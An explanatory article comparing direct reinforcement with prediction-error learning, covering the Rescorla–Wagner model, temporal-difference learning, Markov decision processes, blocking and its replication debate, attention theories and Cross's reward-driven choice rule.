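# Direct reinforcement and prediction-error learning, and what each leads a learner to optimise

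## What are the two ways a reward can drive learning?

Reward learning is the process by which an animal or a machine changes its behaviour or expectations after good and bad outcomes. There are two standard accounts of how a reward causes this change. In direct reinforcement, the reward itself drives the change, so a drop of sugar strengthens whatever led to it by the same amount whether or not the learner expected it. In prediction-error learning, the difference between the reward and the learner's prediction drives the change, so a fully expected drop of sugar changes nothing.

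Some researchers hold that only prediction-error learning can produce a learner that works towards reward over the long run, even though the two methods look similar when written down.

### Cues, actions and outcomes

Most of the vocabulary comes from two kinds of animal experiment. In the first, classical conditioning, a cue comes before an outcome, and the animal starts responding to the cue. Ivan Pavlov sounded a metronome (the cue) shortly before giving a dog food (the outcome), regardless of what the dog did. After several repetitions, the dog salivated (the response) to the metronome much as it did to the food.

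In instrumental conditioning, the outcome depends on the animal's own action. Edward Thorndike shut cats in boxes with food visible outside. One box opened only after the cat had pressed a platform, clawed a string and pushed a bar. At first the cats scratched and bit at everything, but with practice they got out faster, and in one case the time fell from 300 seconds to 6 or 7. Dudhabhate and Costa (2026), in *A brief history of dopamine prediction errors*, summarise the "law of effect" that Thorndike drew from this work: actions with pleasant outcomes become more likely, and actions with unpleasant outcomes less likely.

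Expectation plays no part in that law, so it is most naturally read as direct reinforcement. Prediction errors became central to learning theory with a model that Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner published in 1972. In their model, the more unexpected an outcome is, the more it changes an association.

### One equation, two signals

Both rules fit the same form:

change in w = α × x × reinforcement signal

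Here w is the associative strength, the learned weight that links a cue to an outcome or a response. The learning rate α is a small positive number that sets how far one experience can move w. The cue x is 1 when the cue is present and 0 when it is absent, so absent cues keep their strengths. The reinforcement signal is the quantity that sets the size and sign of the update, and it is the only place where the rules differ:

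direct reinforcement: signal = r

prediction error: signal = r − prediction

The prediction error is the reward, r, minus the prediction, which is the sum of the strengths of all the cues present. It concerns only the reward on the present trial, so "immediate-reward error" is a more exact name.

Suppose a tone has a strength of 0.8, food counts as 1 and the learning rate is 0.1. If food follows the tone, direct reinforcement adds 0.1 × 1 = 0.1 to the tone's strength, while the error rule adds 0.1 × (1 − 0.8) = 0.02. If no food follows, direct reinforcement changes nothing, because the reward is zero, while the error rule subtracts 0.1 × 0.8 = 0.08.

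The same form applies to instrumental learning, except that each weight belongs to an action in a situation, and x is 1 for the action the animal took.

The learner learns from a reinforcement signal, which may be the task's reward itself or something the learner calculates from it. Direct reinforcement is the special case in which the signal equals the reward. Modellers have tried both direct reinforcement and prediction errors for the fruit fly brain. In *Learning with reinforcement prediction errors*, Bennett, Philippides and Nowotny (2021) started from models in which dopamine neurons signal "absolute reinforcement", and proposed that those neurons signal prediction errors instead.

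### When actions change what comes next

A foraging bee has a harder task than an animal learning that food follows the sound of a metronome, because where the bee flies now determines where it will be next, and so which flowers it can reach. The usual mathematical model of such a task is the Markov decision process (MDP), which has four parts: a set of states, a set of actions, the probabilities P(s′|s, a) that action a in state s leads to state s′, and a reward function R(s, a).

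"Markov" means that the probabilities of what comes next depend only on the present state and action. *Finite Markov Decision Processes*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, treats this as a restriction on the state rather than on the task, so the state must include everything about the past that affects the future.

One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty drink cans in an office. It has two states, high battery and low battery. It can search for cans, wait for someone to bring one or, when the battery is low, go home and recharge. Each can gives the robot a reward of 1. Searching brings in more cans than waiting, but it drains the battery, and if the battery dies, somebody has to rescue the robot, which then gets a reward of -3.

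A policy is the rule, possibly random, by which the learner picks an action in each state. The return is the sum of all later rewards, each discounted by its delay:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

where r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after it, and so on. The discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1 and is the weight given to a reward one step later. Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), a survey of the field, gives a feel for the numbers: at γ = 0.99, an agent that needs 15 steps to reach a reward of 1 has a discounted reward of 0.86, and one that needs 17 steps has 0.84. One can also read 1 − γ as the chance that the whole interaction ends at the next step. At γ = 0 only the immediate reward counts, and the learner is "myopic".

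The value of a state, V(s), is the expected return when a learner starts in state s and follows its policy. The value of an action, Q(s, a), is the expected return when the learner takes action a in state s and then follows its policy. Both depend on the policy, because later rewards depend on later actions.

The robot's action with the highest immediate reward may not have the highest value. Suppose a search brings in 2 cans on average and a wait brings in 1, a search on a high battery leaves it low half the time, a search on a low battery drains it completely half the time, and γ is 0.9. On a low battery, the average immediate reward is then −0.5 for searching, 0 for recharging and 1 for waiting, so a myopic robot waits. Waiting doesn't change the charge, so the robot goes on waiting for ever, and its return is 1/(1 − 0.9) = 10. Recharging is the best action on a low battery, even though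 it brings no immediate reward. A robot that recharges when low and searches when high has an expected return of about 12.4 from the same starting point.

Pavlov's experiment involves no such trade-off, because the experimenter decides which cue comes next and whether food follows, regardless of how the dog responds. The contextual bandit is an intermediate case. The learner sees a situation, picks an action and gets a reward that depends on both, but its action does not affect which situation comes next. Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* gives the example of online advertising, where the choice of advertisement affects whether a visitor clicks but not which web pages visitors view next.

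*Finite Markov Decision Processes* points out that if actions influence only the immediate reward, a learner maximises its return by maximising each immediate reward separately. An experiment made of isolated trials therefore cannot show whether an animal acts for the long term, because a myopic animal and a farsighted one would make the same choices.

### The claim that direct reinforcement is not enough

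This gap between conditioning trials and full MDPs is central to Lochner, Honerkamp and colleagues' argument in *Reinforcement learning as a robotics-inspired framework for insect navigation* (2024). They ask how the mushroom body, a paired structure in the insect brain that is crucial for learning and memory, could run the kind of reinforcement learning used in robots.

They fault the standard model of the mushroom body for predicting only the immediate reward, whereas reinforcement learning is about cumulative reward. They also object that its dopamine neurons deliver the external reward itself, which they call direct reinforcement. The methods they favour use a temporal-difference (TD) error, δ = r + γV(next state) − V(present state), whose target includes the learner's own prediction for the next state.

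They conclude from this that an MDP "cannot be learned using direct reinforcement". They reason that the task provides no correct long-term value against which the learner could check its prediction. On their account, the mushroom body could therefore run reinforcement learning only if its neurons could compute prediction errors.

When the can-collecting robot waits and gets a can, that can is a sample of the immediate reward for waiting, so the robot can check its prediction of that reward right away. The figure of 12.4 for recharging is a sum over rewards still to come and depends on what the robot does later, so the robot gets no sample of it when it recharges. If the robot learns about each action only from the reward that comes with it, recharging gets a signal of zero every time and waiting gets a positive one, so direct reinforcement in this form teaches the robot to wait.

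That seems right, but the missing ground truth is a problem for some prediction errors too. Suppose the robot predicts the next reward and learns from the difference. It will correctly learn to predict 0 for recharging and 1 for waiting, and it will still wait. Lochner and colleagues recognise this. They class the error in the fly model of Bennett and colleagues as a single-step error of the Rescorla–Wagner type, and they add further assumptions to turn it into a TD error. A TD error makes a learner look further ahead because it uses a different target, not merely because it subtracts a prediction.

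A learner can estimate a state's value without using its own next prediction as a stand-in for later rewards. It follows its policy, records the return that comes after each visit to the state, and averages those returns. The returns arrive late and are noisy, but *Finite Markov Decision Processes* explains that their average converges on the state's value as the number of visits grows.

Other passages in the insect paper suggest that the claim is narrower than its wording. Lochner and colleagues mention policy-gradient methods, which adjust the policy without going through a value function, but set them aside because value-based methods have the strongest connection to insect neuroscience. They also describe a mushroom-body model of motor learning that compares the cumulative reward of one episode with that of another, and say this model is essentially optimising an MDP. In context, their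 sentence is probably about how a learner acquires a prediction of value. Taken literally, it covers every learner that faces an MDP, which is a much broader claim that needs testing.

The paper calls long-term reward "ill-defined" in the isolated trials because the experimenter determines it. This is slightly overstated. If the experimenter follows a fixed schedule, each cue has a well-defined expected return, which the animal could learn to predict even though it cannot change it.

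### Three questions inside the claim

Much of the difficulty comes from treating three questions as one:

- Is the reinforcement signal a reward or an error?
- Does it train a prediction or a policy?
- How far ahead does its target look?

The question about predictions and policies is the easiest to overlook, because the same weight w can represent either. A prediction can be right or wrong in a sense that a tendency to act cannot. If a learner chooses by comparing the strengths of its available actions, adding 1,000 to every strength leaves its behaviour the same. Nothing has gone wrong if the strengths are only preferences, but if they are predictions of reward, every one is now badly wrong. A lack of ground truth is therefore a direct obstacle to learning a prediction, whereas a policy has no correct number to match and only has to shift towards the actions that lead to more reward.

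An animal's behaviour often doesn't show which of the two it has learned. Webb (2024), in *Beyond prediction error*, gives the example of a fly that is more attracted to an odour after encountering it with sugar. The fly may have linked the odour to the taste of sugar, to a movement towards the odour, or to a predicted value that can guide many different movements. Webb thinks the last interpretation is becoming dominant, but the fly's movement towards the odour would fit more than one of them. The Rescorla–Wagner model is similarly ambiguous. Among its limitations, Dudhabhate and Costa list that "associative strength" has no clear meaning beyond the relation between the outcome and the response, and that the model does not represent time, so it can only describe learning from one trial to the next.

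Engineers' methods show that the answers can vary separately. *Is Deep Hedging Reinforcement Learning?* (2026), which sets out Sutton and Barto's classification of learning algorithms, treats the choice between learning values and learning a policy as one of two largely independent axes. Neither axis is part of the definition of reinforcement learning. The paper's main example of direct policy search is REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. REINFORCE runs a whole trajectory and then adjusts the policy based on the return, with no value function or TD update. Actor–critic methods learn values and a policy at the same time, using a critic's value predictions to help train the policy.

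| Learning rule | Reinforcement signal | What it trains | How far ahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard mushroom-body model, as Lochner and colleagues describe it | Reward | Prediction | Immediate reward |
| Rescorla–Wagner | Immediate-reward error | Prediction | Immediate reward |
| TD learning | TD error | Prediction | Return |
| REINFORCE, basic form | Return, with no prediction subtracted | Policy | Return |
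| Actor–critic with a TD critic | TD error | Prediction and policy | Return |

Rescorla–Wagner learning ignores later rewards even though it uses a prediction error. REINFORCE targets the whole return without subtracting a prediction. Whether REINFORCE counts as direct reinforcement is debatable, because its signal is a sum of rewards and the strict definition uses a single reward r.

Lochner and colleagues could be claiming only that raw reward cannot teach a learner the values V or Q, or more broadly that no learner driven by raw reward could ever learn to recharge when waiting gives more immediate reward. A single raw-reward learner that did so would refute the broader claim, but the narrower one could still be true.

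## What does each rule learn in conditioning, and which one fits animals?

Classical conditioning is useful for comparing the two rules because the animal has nothing to plan, and we can use simple arithmetic to work out what each rule would learn from the same trials.

### One cue on its own

Suppose food worth 1 follows a tone, and the learning rate is 0.2. Under direct reinforcement, each pairing adds 0.2 to the tone's strength, w, so w is 2 after 10 pairings and 20 after 100. Under the error rule, each pairing closes a fifth of the gap between w and 1. After n pairings, w is 1 − 0.8ⁿ, which is 0.89 after 10 pairings and practically 1 after 100.

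If food follows the tone on only half the trials, direct reinforcement leaves w unchanged when the reward is omitted, so w keeps climbing at half the speed, to about 10 after 100 trials. The error rule brings w to around 0.5, where a reward adds 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.1 and an omission subtracts 0.1. With a learning rate as high as 0.2, w keeps fluctuating around 0.5. A lower rate would make the fluctuations smaller.

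Under direct reinforcement, w is the total reward that has come with the cue, multiplied by α, while under the error rule it is an estimate of the average reward. The total depends on how often the animal has met the cue as well as how good the cue is. After 200 presentations, the half-rewarded tone therefore has a strength of about 20 under direct reinforcement, twice that of an always-rewarded tone that the animal has met 50 times.

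A ceiling on w would stop it from growing forever, which no synapse can do, but the learner would eventually be unable to tell a better cue from a worse one. With a ceiling of 1, a cue that brings a reward of 1 reaches the ceiling on the fifth pairing and a cue that brings 0.5 reaches it on the tenth, after which both cues have the same weight.

Direct reinforcement also has trouble explaining extinction, the decline in responding when the cue is repeatedly presented without food. Ten such presentations lower the error rule's w from 0.89 to 0.10 but leave the direct rule's w at 2. Bach Lab's *Benchmark list* (2026) gives extinction the top grade, AA, which Bach Lab's *Associative Learning Benchmarks* reserves for findings that hold across laboratories and generalise widely across species, reinforcers and types of response.

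### Where the error rule comes from

One can derive the error rule by asking for accurate predictions. *Learning to predict*, a chapter of the textbook *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, does so with gradient descent, a method that nudges each weight in whichever direction makes the mistakes smaller. Write p for the prediction, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …, and measure the mistake on one trial by half the squared error:

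L = ½(r − p)²

If wᵢ rises slightly, L changes at the rate −xᵢ(r − p). To shrink L, the learner moves wᵢ the other way, by a step of size α:

change in wᵢ = α × xᵢ × (r − p)

Under the error rule, the weights stop drifting once the errors average zero. For a single cue, this happens when w equals the average reward.

Direct reinforcement has a similar derivation but a different goal. Its update, α × xᵢ × r, is a step in the direction that increases the product r × p fastest. When the reward is positive, a bigger p always makes that product bigger, so the product has no maximum and w never settles on a final value.

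### Direct reinforcement with decay

Suppose instead that the tone's strength fades a little every time the tone comes on, while the reward strengthens it as before:

change in w = αr − αw

This equals α(r − w), which is the error rule for a lone cue. Because fading subtracts αw, a learner can arrive at the average reward without any neuron that signals a prediction error. Better cues still end up stronger than worse ones when strengthening and fading have different rates. For example, if reward strengthens the link at a rate of 0.2 and fading weakens it at 0.1, w settles at twice the average reward.

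The fading must depend on the cue's presence, because if it depended only on time, an animal would lose the response just by waiting in its home cage. If fading happens only when the cue is present, no behavioural experiment with a single cue can distinguish this rule from the error rule.

If Lochner and colleagues mean that a learner cannot learn a prediction from raw reward, their claim is too strong for immediate reward, because a fading weight is enough to learn that prediction. The claim could still be right for later rewards.

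### When two cues come together

To tell the rules apart one has to combine cues. If each cue's strength fades separately, the rule for cue i is:

change in wᵢ = α × xᵢ × (r − wᵢ)

Robert Bush and Frederick Mosteller published a learning rule of this form in 1951. Each cue has its own error, which compares the reward with that cue's strength alone. Rescorla and Wagner subtracted the whole prediction, p, instead of wᵢ, so in their model all the cues present share one error. Fixman, Abati and colleagues (2026), in *PALMS*, a description of software that simulates conditioning models, single out this shared error as the model's crucial innovation over earlier rules. (The full model also gives each cue and each outcome a salience, which scales the learning rate, so that animals learn faster about a loud tone than about a faint one.)

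A two-phase experiment shows the difference. In phase 1, food follows a tone until the tone's strength is 1. In phase 2, food follows the tone and a new light together. With separate errors, the light's error on the first trial of phase 2 is 1 − 0 = 1, so the light gains strength just as it would if paired with any other stimulus. With a shared error, the prediction is already 1 + 0 = 1, so the error is zero. The light then gains no strength even though food follows it every time, a result psychologists call blocking.

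Leon Kamin found blocking in rats in the late 1960s, before the model existed. His rats pressed a bar for food, and he measured how much they stopped pressing during a cue that signalled a shock. The models treat a shock, like food, as an outcome of size 1, and the strength then represents fear. Seraganian (2022) describes the experiment in *Strawman argument characterises critique of Kamin blocking effect*. Rats in the experimental group had 16 trials in which a foot shock followed a noise, then eight in which it followed the noise and a light together. The control group had only the eight trials with both cues. Kamin then tested the light alone. His measure, the suppression ratio, is the number of presses during the cue divided by the total during the cue and an equal period before it, so 0.5 means no fear and 0 means that the rat stopped pressing altogether. The ratio was 0.45 in the experimental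 group and about 0.05 in the control group.

Only the shared error gives the light a different strength in Kamin's experimental and control groups. With the number of trials Kamin used and a learning rate of 0.2 for every cue, it gives 0.01 in the experimental group and 0.49 in the control group. Separate errors give 0.83 in both groups, and plain direct reinforcement gives 1.6 in both.

Kamin found that eight pairings of either the noise or the light with shock produced about the same fear. Blocking also worked in reverse, with training on the light blocking the noise. When he replaced the 80-decibel noise with one of 50 decibels and trained it together with the light from the start, the rats showed almost no fear of the noise, although it could produce fear when trained alone. A shared error also explains this effect, called overshadowing, because the more salient cue gains strength faster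 and leaves less error for the other.

### Contingency, inhibition and overexpectation

There was evidence besides blocking from the start. In 1968 Rescorla gave groups of rats shocks with a probability of 0.4 during two-minute tones. He varied the probability of shock in equal periods without the tone from 0 to 0.4 across the groups. The tone and the shock coincided equally often in every group, but rats that got no shocks outside the tone became very afraid of it, while rats for which the two probabilities were equal showed practically no fear.

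A shared error explains this if the experimental box counts as a cue that is always present. When the tone is off, the box is the only cue, so its strength settles at the background rate of shock. When the tone is on, the strengths of the box and the tone must add up to 0.4. The tone therefore reaches 0.4 with no background shocks, 0.3 with a background rate of 0.1, and zero with a background rate of 0.4. With separate errors, the tone would reach 0.4 in every group. Bach Lab gives a grade of AA to a closely related result, in which extra unsignalled outcomes between the pairings weaken the response.

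In conditioned inhibition, an animal learns about a cue from the absence of an expected reward. Food follows cue B when it appears alone, but not when it appears with cue A. Under the shared error, B's value approaches 1, and A's approaches −1 so that the two together predict no food. With separate errors, or with plain direct reinforcement, A's value starts at 0 and stays there because A is never paired with food.

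A strength below zero should show up in two ways. Adding A to another cue that signals food should reduce the response to that cue (the summation test), and animals should be slow to learn that A signals food (the retardation test). At a learning rate of 0.2, a cue that starts at −1 takes three pairings with food to get back to about zero, by which time a new cue would be at 0.49. Experimenters want both tests because either result alone could have another explanation. An animal that ignored A would be slow to learn about it, and an animal distracted by A would respond less to any cue presented with it. Bach Lab gives conditioned inhibition a grade of A, one step below the top, and lists snails, rats, pigeons, dogs and humans among the species that show it.

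An inhibitor can also protect another cue from extinction. If cue A has a strength of 1 and the inhibitor B has a strength of −1, the animal expects nothing when they appear together. If no outcome follows, the shared error is zero and A keeps its strength. With separate errors, A would lose strength on every such trial, just as it does when presented alone. Animals do respond more to A after this treatment than after ordinary extinction.

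Two further effects are stronger evidence because models of this kind predicted them before anyone had looked for them, as Soto points out in *Contemporary associative learning theory predicts failures to obtain blocking*. One is superconditioning. If cue A is at −1 and food now follows A together with a new cue X, the first error is 1 − (−1) = 2, so X gains strength twice as fast at first as it would alone. After three pairings X is at 0.78, against 0.49 for a cue trained by itself. Bach Lab gives this effect a grade of A and knows of no null findings, though there have been few attempts.

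The other is overexpectation. The experimenter trains A and B separately until each has a strength of 1, then presents them together with the usual single reward. The animal predicts 2 and gets 1, so both cues lose strength, and with equal learning rates they end at 0.5 each. This is a sharp test because the three rules predict different directions of change. Direct reinforcement adds to both cues, separate errors leave both at 1, and only the shared error makes more rewarded training weaken the response. Rescorla reported the weakening in 1970, but the evidence is thinner here. Bach Lab grades overexpectation B because there are only a few demonstrations and some results are negative.

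Extinguishing two trained cues together should work on the same principle, since a prediction of 2 and an outcome of 0 give an error of −2. This does produce deeper extinction than extinguishing one cue alone, but *Alpha-2 agonism in the locus coeruleus impairs learning* points out that the animals might just be reacting to an unfamiliar combination. It therefore compares this pair with a trained cue and a never-rewarded cue presented together, which are equally unfamiliar as a combination but give an error of only −1.

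| Finding | Direct reinforcement | Separate errors (or direct reinforcement with decay) | Shared error | Bach Lab's grade |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction of a lone cue | Cue keeps its strength | Cue loses strength | Cue loses strength | AA |
| Extra unsignalled outcomes weaken the response | No effect | No effect | Cue loses strength | AA |
| Blocking | New cue gains as usual | New cue gains as usual | New cue gains little | A |
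| Conditioned inhibition | Strength stays at 0 | Strength stays at 0 | Strength below 0 | A |
| Protection from extinction | Cue keeps its strength with or without the inhibitor | Cue loses strength either way | Cue keeps its strength beside the inhibitor | A |
| Overexpectation | Both cues gain | No change | Both cues lose | B |

Plain direct reinforcement gets even extinction wrong. Adding decay corrects the rule for a single cue but doesn't help when cues interact, so on this evidence the shared-error rule clearly fits animals best of the three.

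### Fifteen failures to find blocking

*The elusive nature of the blocking effect* (Maes, Boddez and colleagues, 2016) threw some doubt on blocking, the best-known item in that table. It reported 15 experiments on mice and rats, using procedures close to ones that had worked for others, and none gave a significant blocking effect. The group had not picked out the failures, because these were all the blocking experiments in animals that the senior author had run or supervised since 2004, except two early studies that also failed and whose details they could not recover.

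Maes and colleagues' design differs from Kamin's in the control group. The experimental animals first learned that A signalled the outcome, while the control animals learned the same about another cue, B. Both groups then received A and X together, paired with the outcome, before being tested on X. Some experiments used fear and others used food, and the number of animals ranged from 8 to 60. The pooled results gave a Bayes factor of 0.13, so the data were nearly eight times as probable if there was no blocking effect as under the alternative hypothesis they tested.

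The largest experiment was a preregistered replication of a published study that had found blocking, with 30 rats per group and an estimated power above 0.90. Its result is less decisive than its size and power suggest, because rats in both groups hardly responded to X, which left little responding in the control group for blocking to reduce. One later session of pairing X with food was enough to produce some responding, so the rats could learn about X, and its partner cues had probably overshadowed it. Maes and colleagues saw the problem and repeated the analysis without this experiment and two others with the same fault, which gave a Bayes factor of 0.16.

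They also pointed out that Kamin's experimental rats had 24 shocks and his control rats had eight, so weaker fear in the experimental group could partly reflect rats getting used to shocks. Other common controls also have faults. Some researchers give the control group unsignalled outcomes, which seem to raise its later responding. Others teach the control animals that their first cue signals nothing. This makes that cue a weaker competitor, so the animals respond more to X than they would if it had been trained alongside an ordinary cue. Each of these faults can make blocking appear where there is none, or make it look stronger than it is.

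Soto replied that newer theories would have predicted most of the failures. In 10 of the 15 experiments, A and X were of the same kind, usually two sounds. In several models, animals treat a combination of similar cues as a single new whole, so what they learned about A doesn't fully carry over to the pair, and blocking is weaker. Excluding those 10 experiments and the three with no response to block leaves two, both in mice. For these, Soto cites work in which a light blocked a sound in mice only after far more training than the mice needed to respond fully to the light.

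In *Failures to replicate blocking are surprising and informative*, Maes, Krypotos and colleagues answered that other laboratories often find blocking with two sounds. They added that blocking disappears in the models only if this merging is assumed to be extreme. They also said that two of the three models Soto simulated predict weak responding to X in both groups, whereas most of the animals had responded to X strongly. Soto says that, as far as he knows, nobody had directly tested the prediction about similar cues. His explanation is plausible, but he goes too far in calling the failures "completely unsurprising".

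Maes and colleagues estimated the power of each same-modality experiment at 0.70 or more. If that were right, the probability of ten failures in a row would be at most 0.3¹⁰, about six in a million. But they calculated power from the effect sizes in published successes, which are probably too large because journals publish successes more often than failures. The ten failures are good evidence that blocking is smaller or less reliable than it appears in published studies, but much weaker evidence that it doesn't exist. Maes and colleagues themselves call it a genuine phenomenon.

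Seraganian adds that Kamin tested the light once, while Maes and colleagues averaged over several unrewarded presentations of X. Responding falls in both groups during such a test, which would shrink any difference between them. The trial-by-trial data are public, so a reanalysis could settle this objection. Seraganian also thinks that unequal salience hid the effect in the early mouse experiments, and calls the whole critique a strawman. That charge seems unfair, since the experiments followed published procedures closely.

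More recent work supports blocking, with some limits. According to the University of Bonn's *New Preprint on 94 Empirical Benchmarks for Associative Learning Models* (2025), 21 specialists reviewed the literature and identified 94 findings solid enough to test theories against. They judged 16 to be general across species and procedures, and another 30 to be highly robust within narrower bounds. Some textbook phenomena that had inspired influential theories were in neither group. By May 2026 the list gave forward blocking, the kind Kamin studied, an A. It describes the conditions for blocking as well known, which is hard to reconcile with the dispute just described, and notes that the opposite effect sometimes occurs for reasons that aren't fully understood.

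Some human studies find no blocking. Quigley, Dymond and colleagues (2025), in *Attribute Conditioning is insensitive to cue competition*, showed people cartoon characters alongside healthy or unhealthy foods. Participants rated the characters accordingly, but the study found no blocking among 245 participants and no overshadowing among another 213. *Equidistant Landmarks Fail to Produce the Blocking Effect in Spatial Learning* also reports no blocking, in healthy adults in a virtual maze. These tasks are very different from giving shocks to rats, so the results are better evidence of how far blocking generalises than of whether Kamin was right.

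Soto thinks the case for a shared error loses little if blocking is fragile, because the theory always rested on competition between cues in general. The grades support his view, since the contingency result is better supported than blocking and conditioned inhibition is at least as well supported.

### What the shared error gets wrong

The Rescorla–Wagner model fails to predict some effects that do replicate. In latent inhibition, an animal that has heard a tone many times with no consequence is later slow to learn that the tone signals food. Bach Lab grades this effect A, with less consistent results in humans, pigeons, fish and invertebrates. During the early presentations, the tone's strength and the reward are both 0, so the error is also 0. The Rescorla–Wagner model and every other rule in the table therefore predict that the animal learns nothing from these presentations.

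Some details of extinction are also hard to explain. Responding often comes back after a few days, or when the experimenter moves the animal to a different box, so the animal cannot have lost everything it had learned. A shared error can explain part of the effect of changing boxes, because the extinction box may become an inhibitor and so protect the cue from losing all its strength. It cannot explain recovery with time alone. Animals also keep responding for longer in extinction if they were rewarded occasionally during training than if they were rewarded every time. An error rule gives the occasionally rewarded cue a lower starting strength, and so wrongly predicts that responding to it will stop sooner.

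One way to explain latent inhibition is to let the learning rate change. *Learning to predict* works through a version in which the animal uses the Kalman filter, a method from engineering, to track its uncertainty about each cue. If its initial uncertainty about a tone and the noise in the reward both have a variance of 1, its learning rate for the tone starts at 1/2. Ten presentations without reward leave the tone's strength at 0 but reduce the animal's uncertainty about it, so the learning rate falls to 1/12.

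The same method handles backward blocking, in which training A alone after A and B together weakens the response to B. The plain model can't do this because it doesn't update a cue that is absent. With the same starting values, one rewarded trial with A and B gives each a strength of 1/3, and also teaches the animal that if one of them deserves more credit, the other deserves less. A rewarded trial with A alone then raises A to 0.6 and lowers B to 0.2. The update still uses a shared error, but the learning rate can be negative for an absent cue. Bach Lab gives backward blocking a grade of B.

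The learning rate also changes in attention theories, but they differ on how. Nicholas Mackintosh proposed in 1975 that animals attend to the cues that best predict the outcome. John Pearce and Geoffrey Hall proposed in 1980 that they attend to cues whose consequences are still uncertain. People learn faster about a cue that has reliably predicted earlier outcomes, which supports Mackintosh's theory. Pearce and Hall's theory is consistent with the finding that rats are slow to learn that a cue signals a strong shock if it has already reliably signalled a weak one. Bach Lab grades each of these results B. Some newer models use both kinds of attention, and Fixman and colleagues describe one that multiplies them together.

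These theories can produce blocking without a shared error in the reinforcement signal. Mackintosh's original model does not sum the strengths of the cues present. In that model, the new light gains little strength because the noise is the better predictor and takes the animal's attention. Fixman and colleagues note that, without this sum, the model has difficulty explaining conditioned inhibition.

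The Pearce–Hall model comes closer still to direct reinforcement. In the revised version that Fixman and colleagues implement, when the outcome is at least as large as the prediction, the gain in strength is

salience × attention × reward

multiplied by a constant. The quantity on the right is the reward itself, with nothing subtracted. The error enters through attention, which the animal updates after each trial:

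new attention = k × |reward − prediction| + (1 − k) × old attention

where k, between 0 and 1, sets how much the latest trial counts. A well-predicted outcome lowers attention to the light, and learning about it dries up. A cue with no consequences also loses attention, which gives latent inhibition. When the outcome falls short of the prediction, a separate inhibitory strength grows in proportion to the shortfall. So this is a mixed rule, in which raw reward drives the gains and errors decide how fast they come and when to reverse them. An experiment that shows learning to depend on surprise does not thereby show that the reinforcement signal is an error.

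### Is blocking a failure to learn?

All these accounts assume that the rat in Kamin's experiment never learned much about the light. In Ralph Miller and Louis Matzel's comparator hypothesis, from 1988, cues compete when the rat responds rather than when it learns. The rat learns that shock follows the light as well as a control rat does. At the test, the light reminds it of the shock both directly and through the noise. The rat responds to the light only to the extent that the direct link signals more shock than the indirect one. The same comparison, with the box in place of the noise, would explain Rescorla's contingency result. Such a rat could learn with a separate error for each cue, or with raw reward and decay.

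*Blocking as a retrieval failure* reports evidence for this from rats. After the trials with both cues, exposing the rats again to the shock, the light or the apparatus reduced blocking, although none of these treatments paired the light with shock. The Rescorla–Wagner model predicts that showing a rat the light without shock will either weaken the light's association with shock or have no effect. *Blocking Is Not 'Pure' Cue Competition* also concludes, from experiments on rats, that interference between separately learned associations contributes to blocking. But Bach Lab gives recovery from blocking only a C and lists it for a single procedure, fear conditioning in rats, so it is weak support for abandoning learning-stage accounts.

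Another account explains blocking as reasoning. If two causes together normally give a stronger shock than one, a rat has reason to think the light does nothing when adding it to the noise leaves the shock unchanged. If effects don't add up, the unchanged shock is no evidence about the light. Beckers, Miller and colleagues found in *Reasoning Rats* that blocking in rats depends on such constraints, and that prior training in which the effects of cues didn't add up weakened it. A fixed error rule doesn't obviously explain this, though a rule that merges cues to varying degrees might reproduce it.

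Soto notes that most current models still keep a shared error. That seems reasonable, since a single subtraction accounts for so much, but we can't tell from behaviour alone whether the animal makes the comparison in its reinforcement signal, in its attention or when it responds. Stimulating dopamine neurons can unblock learning in rats, which suggests that at least some of the comparison happens during learning.

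## What happens when the learner chooses between options?

Direct reinforcement fits conditioning badly because a cue's strength grows with every reward and nothing reduces it. In choice, an action's probability can also fall, because the probabilities of the available actions must add up to 1. A reward that makes one action more likely therefore makes the others less likely.

Thorndike's law of effect gives only the direction of the change. Bush and Mosteller, whose rule for cues gave each cue a separate error, also wrote a rule for choices that fixes the amount. In their model, as *Network formation by reinforcement learning* describes it, the new probabilities are a weighted average of the old ones and a set in which the action just taken has a probability of 1. In 1973 the economist John Cross published a version in which the weight on the action just taken is proportional to the reward.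 With two actions, A and B, and a probability p of choosing A, p changes as follows:

after choosing A: change in p = αr(1 − p)

after choosing B: change in p = −αrp

Rewards run from 0 to 1. If α is 0.1 and p is 0.5, a reward of 1 for choosing A raises p to 0.55, a reward of 0.5 raises it to 0.525, and a reward of 0 leaves it unchanged.

Both lines are cases of αr(a − p), where a is 1 if the learner chose A and 0 if it chose B. The reinforcement signal is the raw reward, r. The p subtracted from a is the probability of choosing A, not the reward the learner expected, so 1 − p is not a reward prediction error, though it is easy to mistake for one.

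### How raw reward finds the better option

Write r₁ for the average reward from choosing A and r₂ for the average reward from choosing B. The learner chooses A with probability p, and p then rises by αr₁(1 − p) on average. It chooses B with probability 1 − p, and p then falls by αr₂p. The expected change, or drift, is

p × αr₁(1 − p) − (1 − p) × αr₂p = αp(1 − p)(r₁ − r₂)

This is positive whenever A gives more reward than B. Every reward for B still strengthens B, but A's rewards shift the preference towards A by more, so the learner comes to prefer the better option without predicting anything.

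*Synaptic theory of Replicator-like melioration* (2010), by the neuroscientist Yonatan Loewenstein, simulates this rule with one option that gives a reward on 75% of trials and another that gives one on 25%. At a learning rate of 0.011, the drift formula predicts that the probability of choosing the better option rises from 0.5 to 0.75 in 200 trials, and the average of 1,000 simulated learners matched this prediction.

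The same drift equals αp(r₁ − average reward), where the average is over all the reward the learner receives from both options. So p tends to rise when A gives more reward than average. The learner doesn't compute this average; the comparison arises because rewards for B lower p.

Biologists call this the replicator equation, which describes how a strategy spreads through a population when its fitness is above average. Tilman Börgers and Rajiv Sarin proved in 1997 that Cross's rule follows the replicator equation in the limit of very small learning steps. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) sums up the dynamics as "Grow what is above average". *Experience-replay Innovative Dynamics* (2025) states the result for two learners playing a game against each other.

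With larger steps, an individual learner can get stuck on the worse option. The factor p(1 − p) is zero at both ends, and *The Evolutionary Dynamics of Independent Learning Agents in Population Games* (2020) notes that the policy stops changing once p reaches 0 or 1. Suppose A always gives a reward of 1, B always gives 0.5, and p starts at 0.5. Each choice of B is rewarded, which makes B more likely next time. About 9% of learners with a learning rate of 0.5, and about 0.3% with a rate of 0.2, will choose B on every trial and never find out that A's reward is twice as large. Others will settle on B after trying A a few times.

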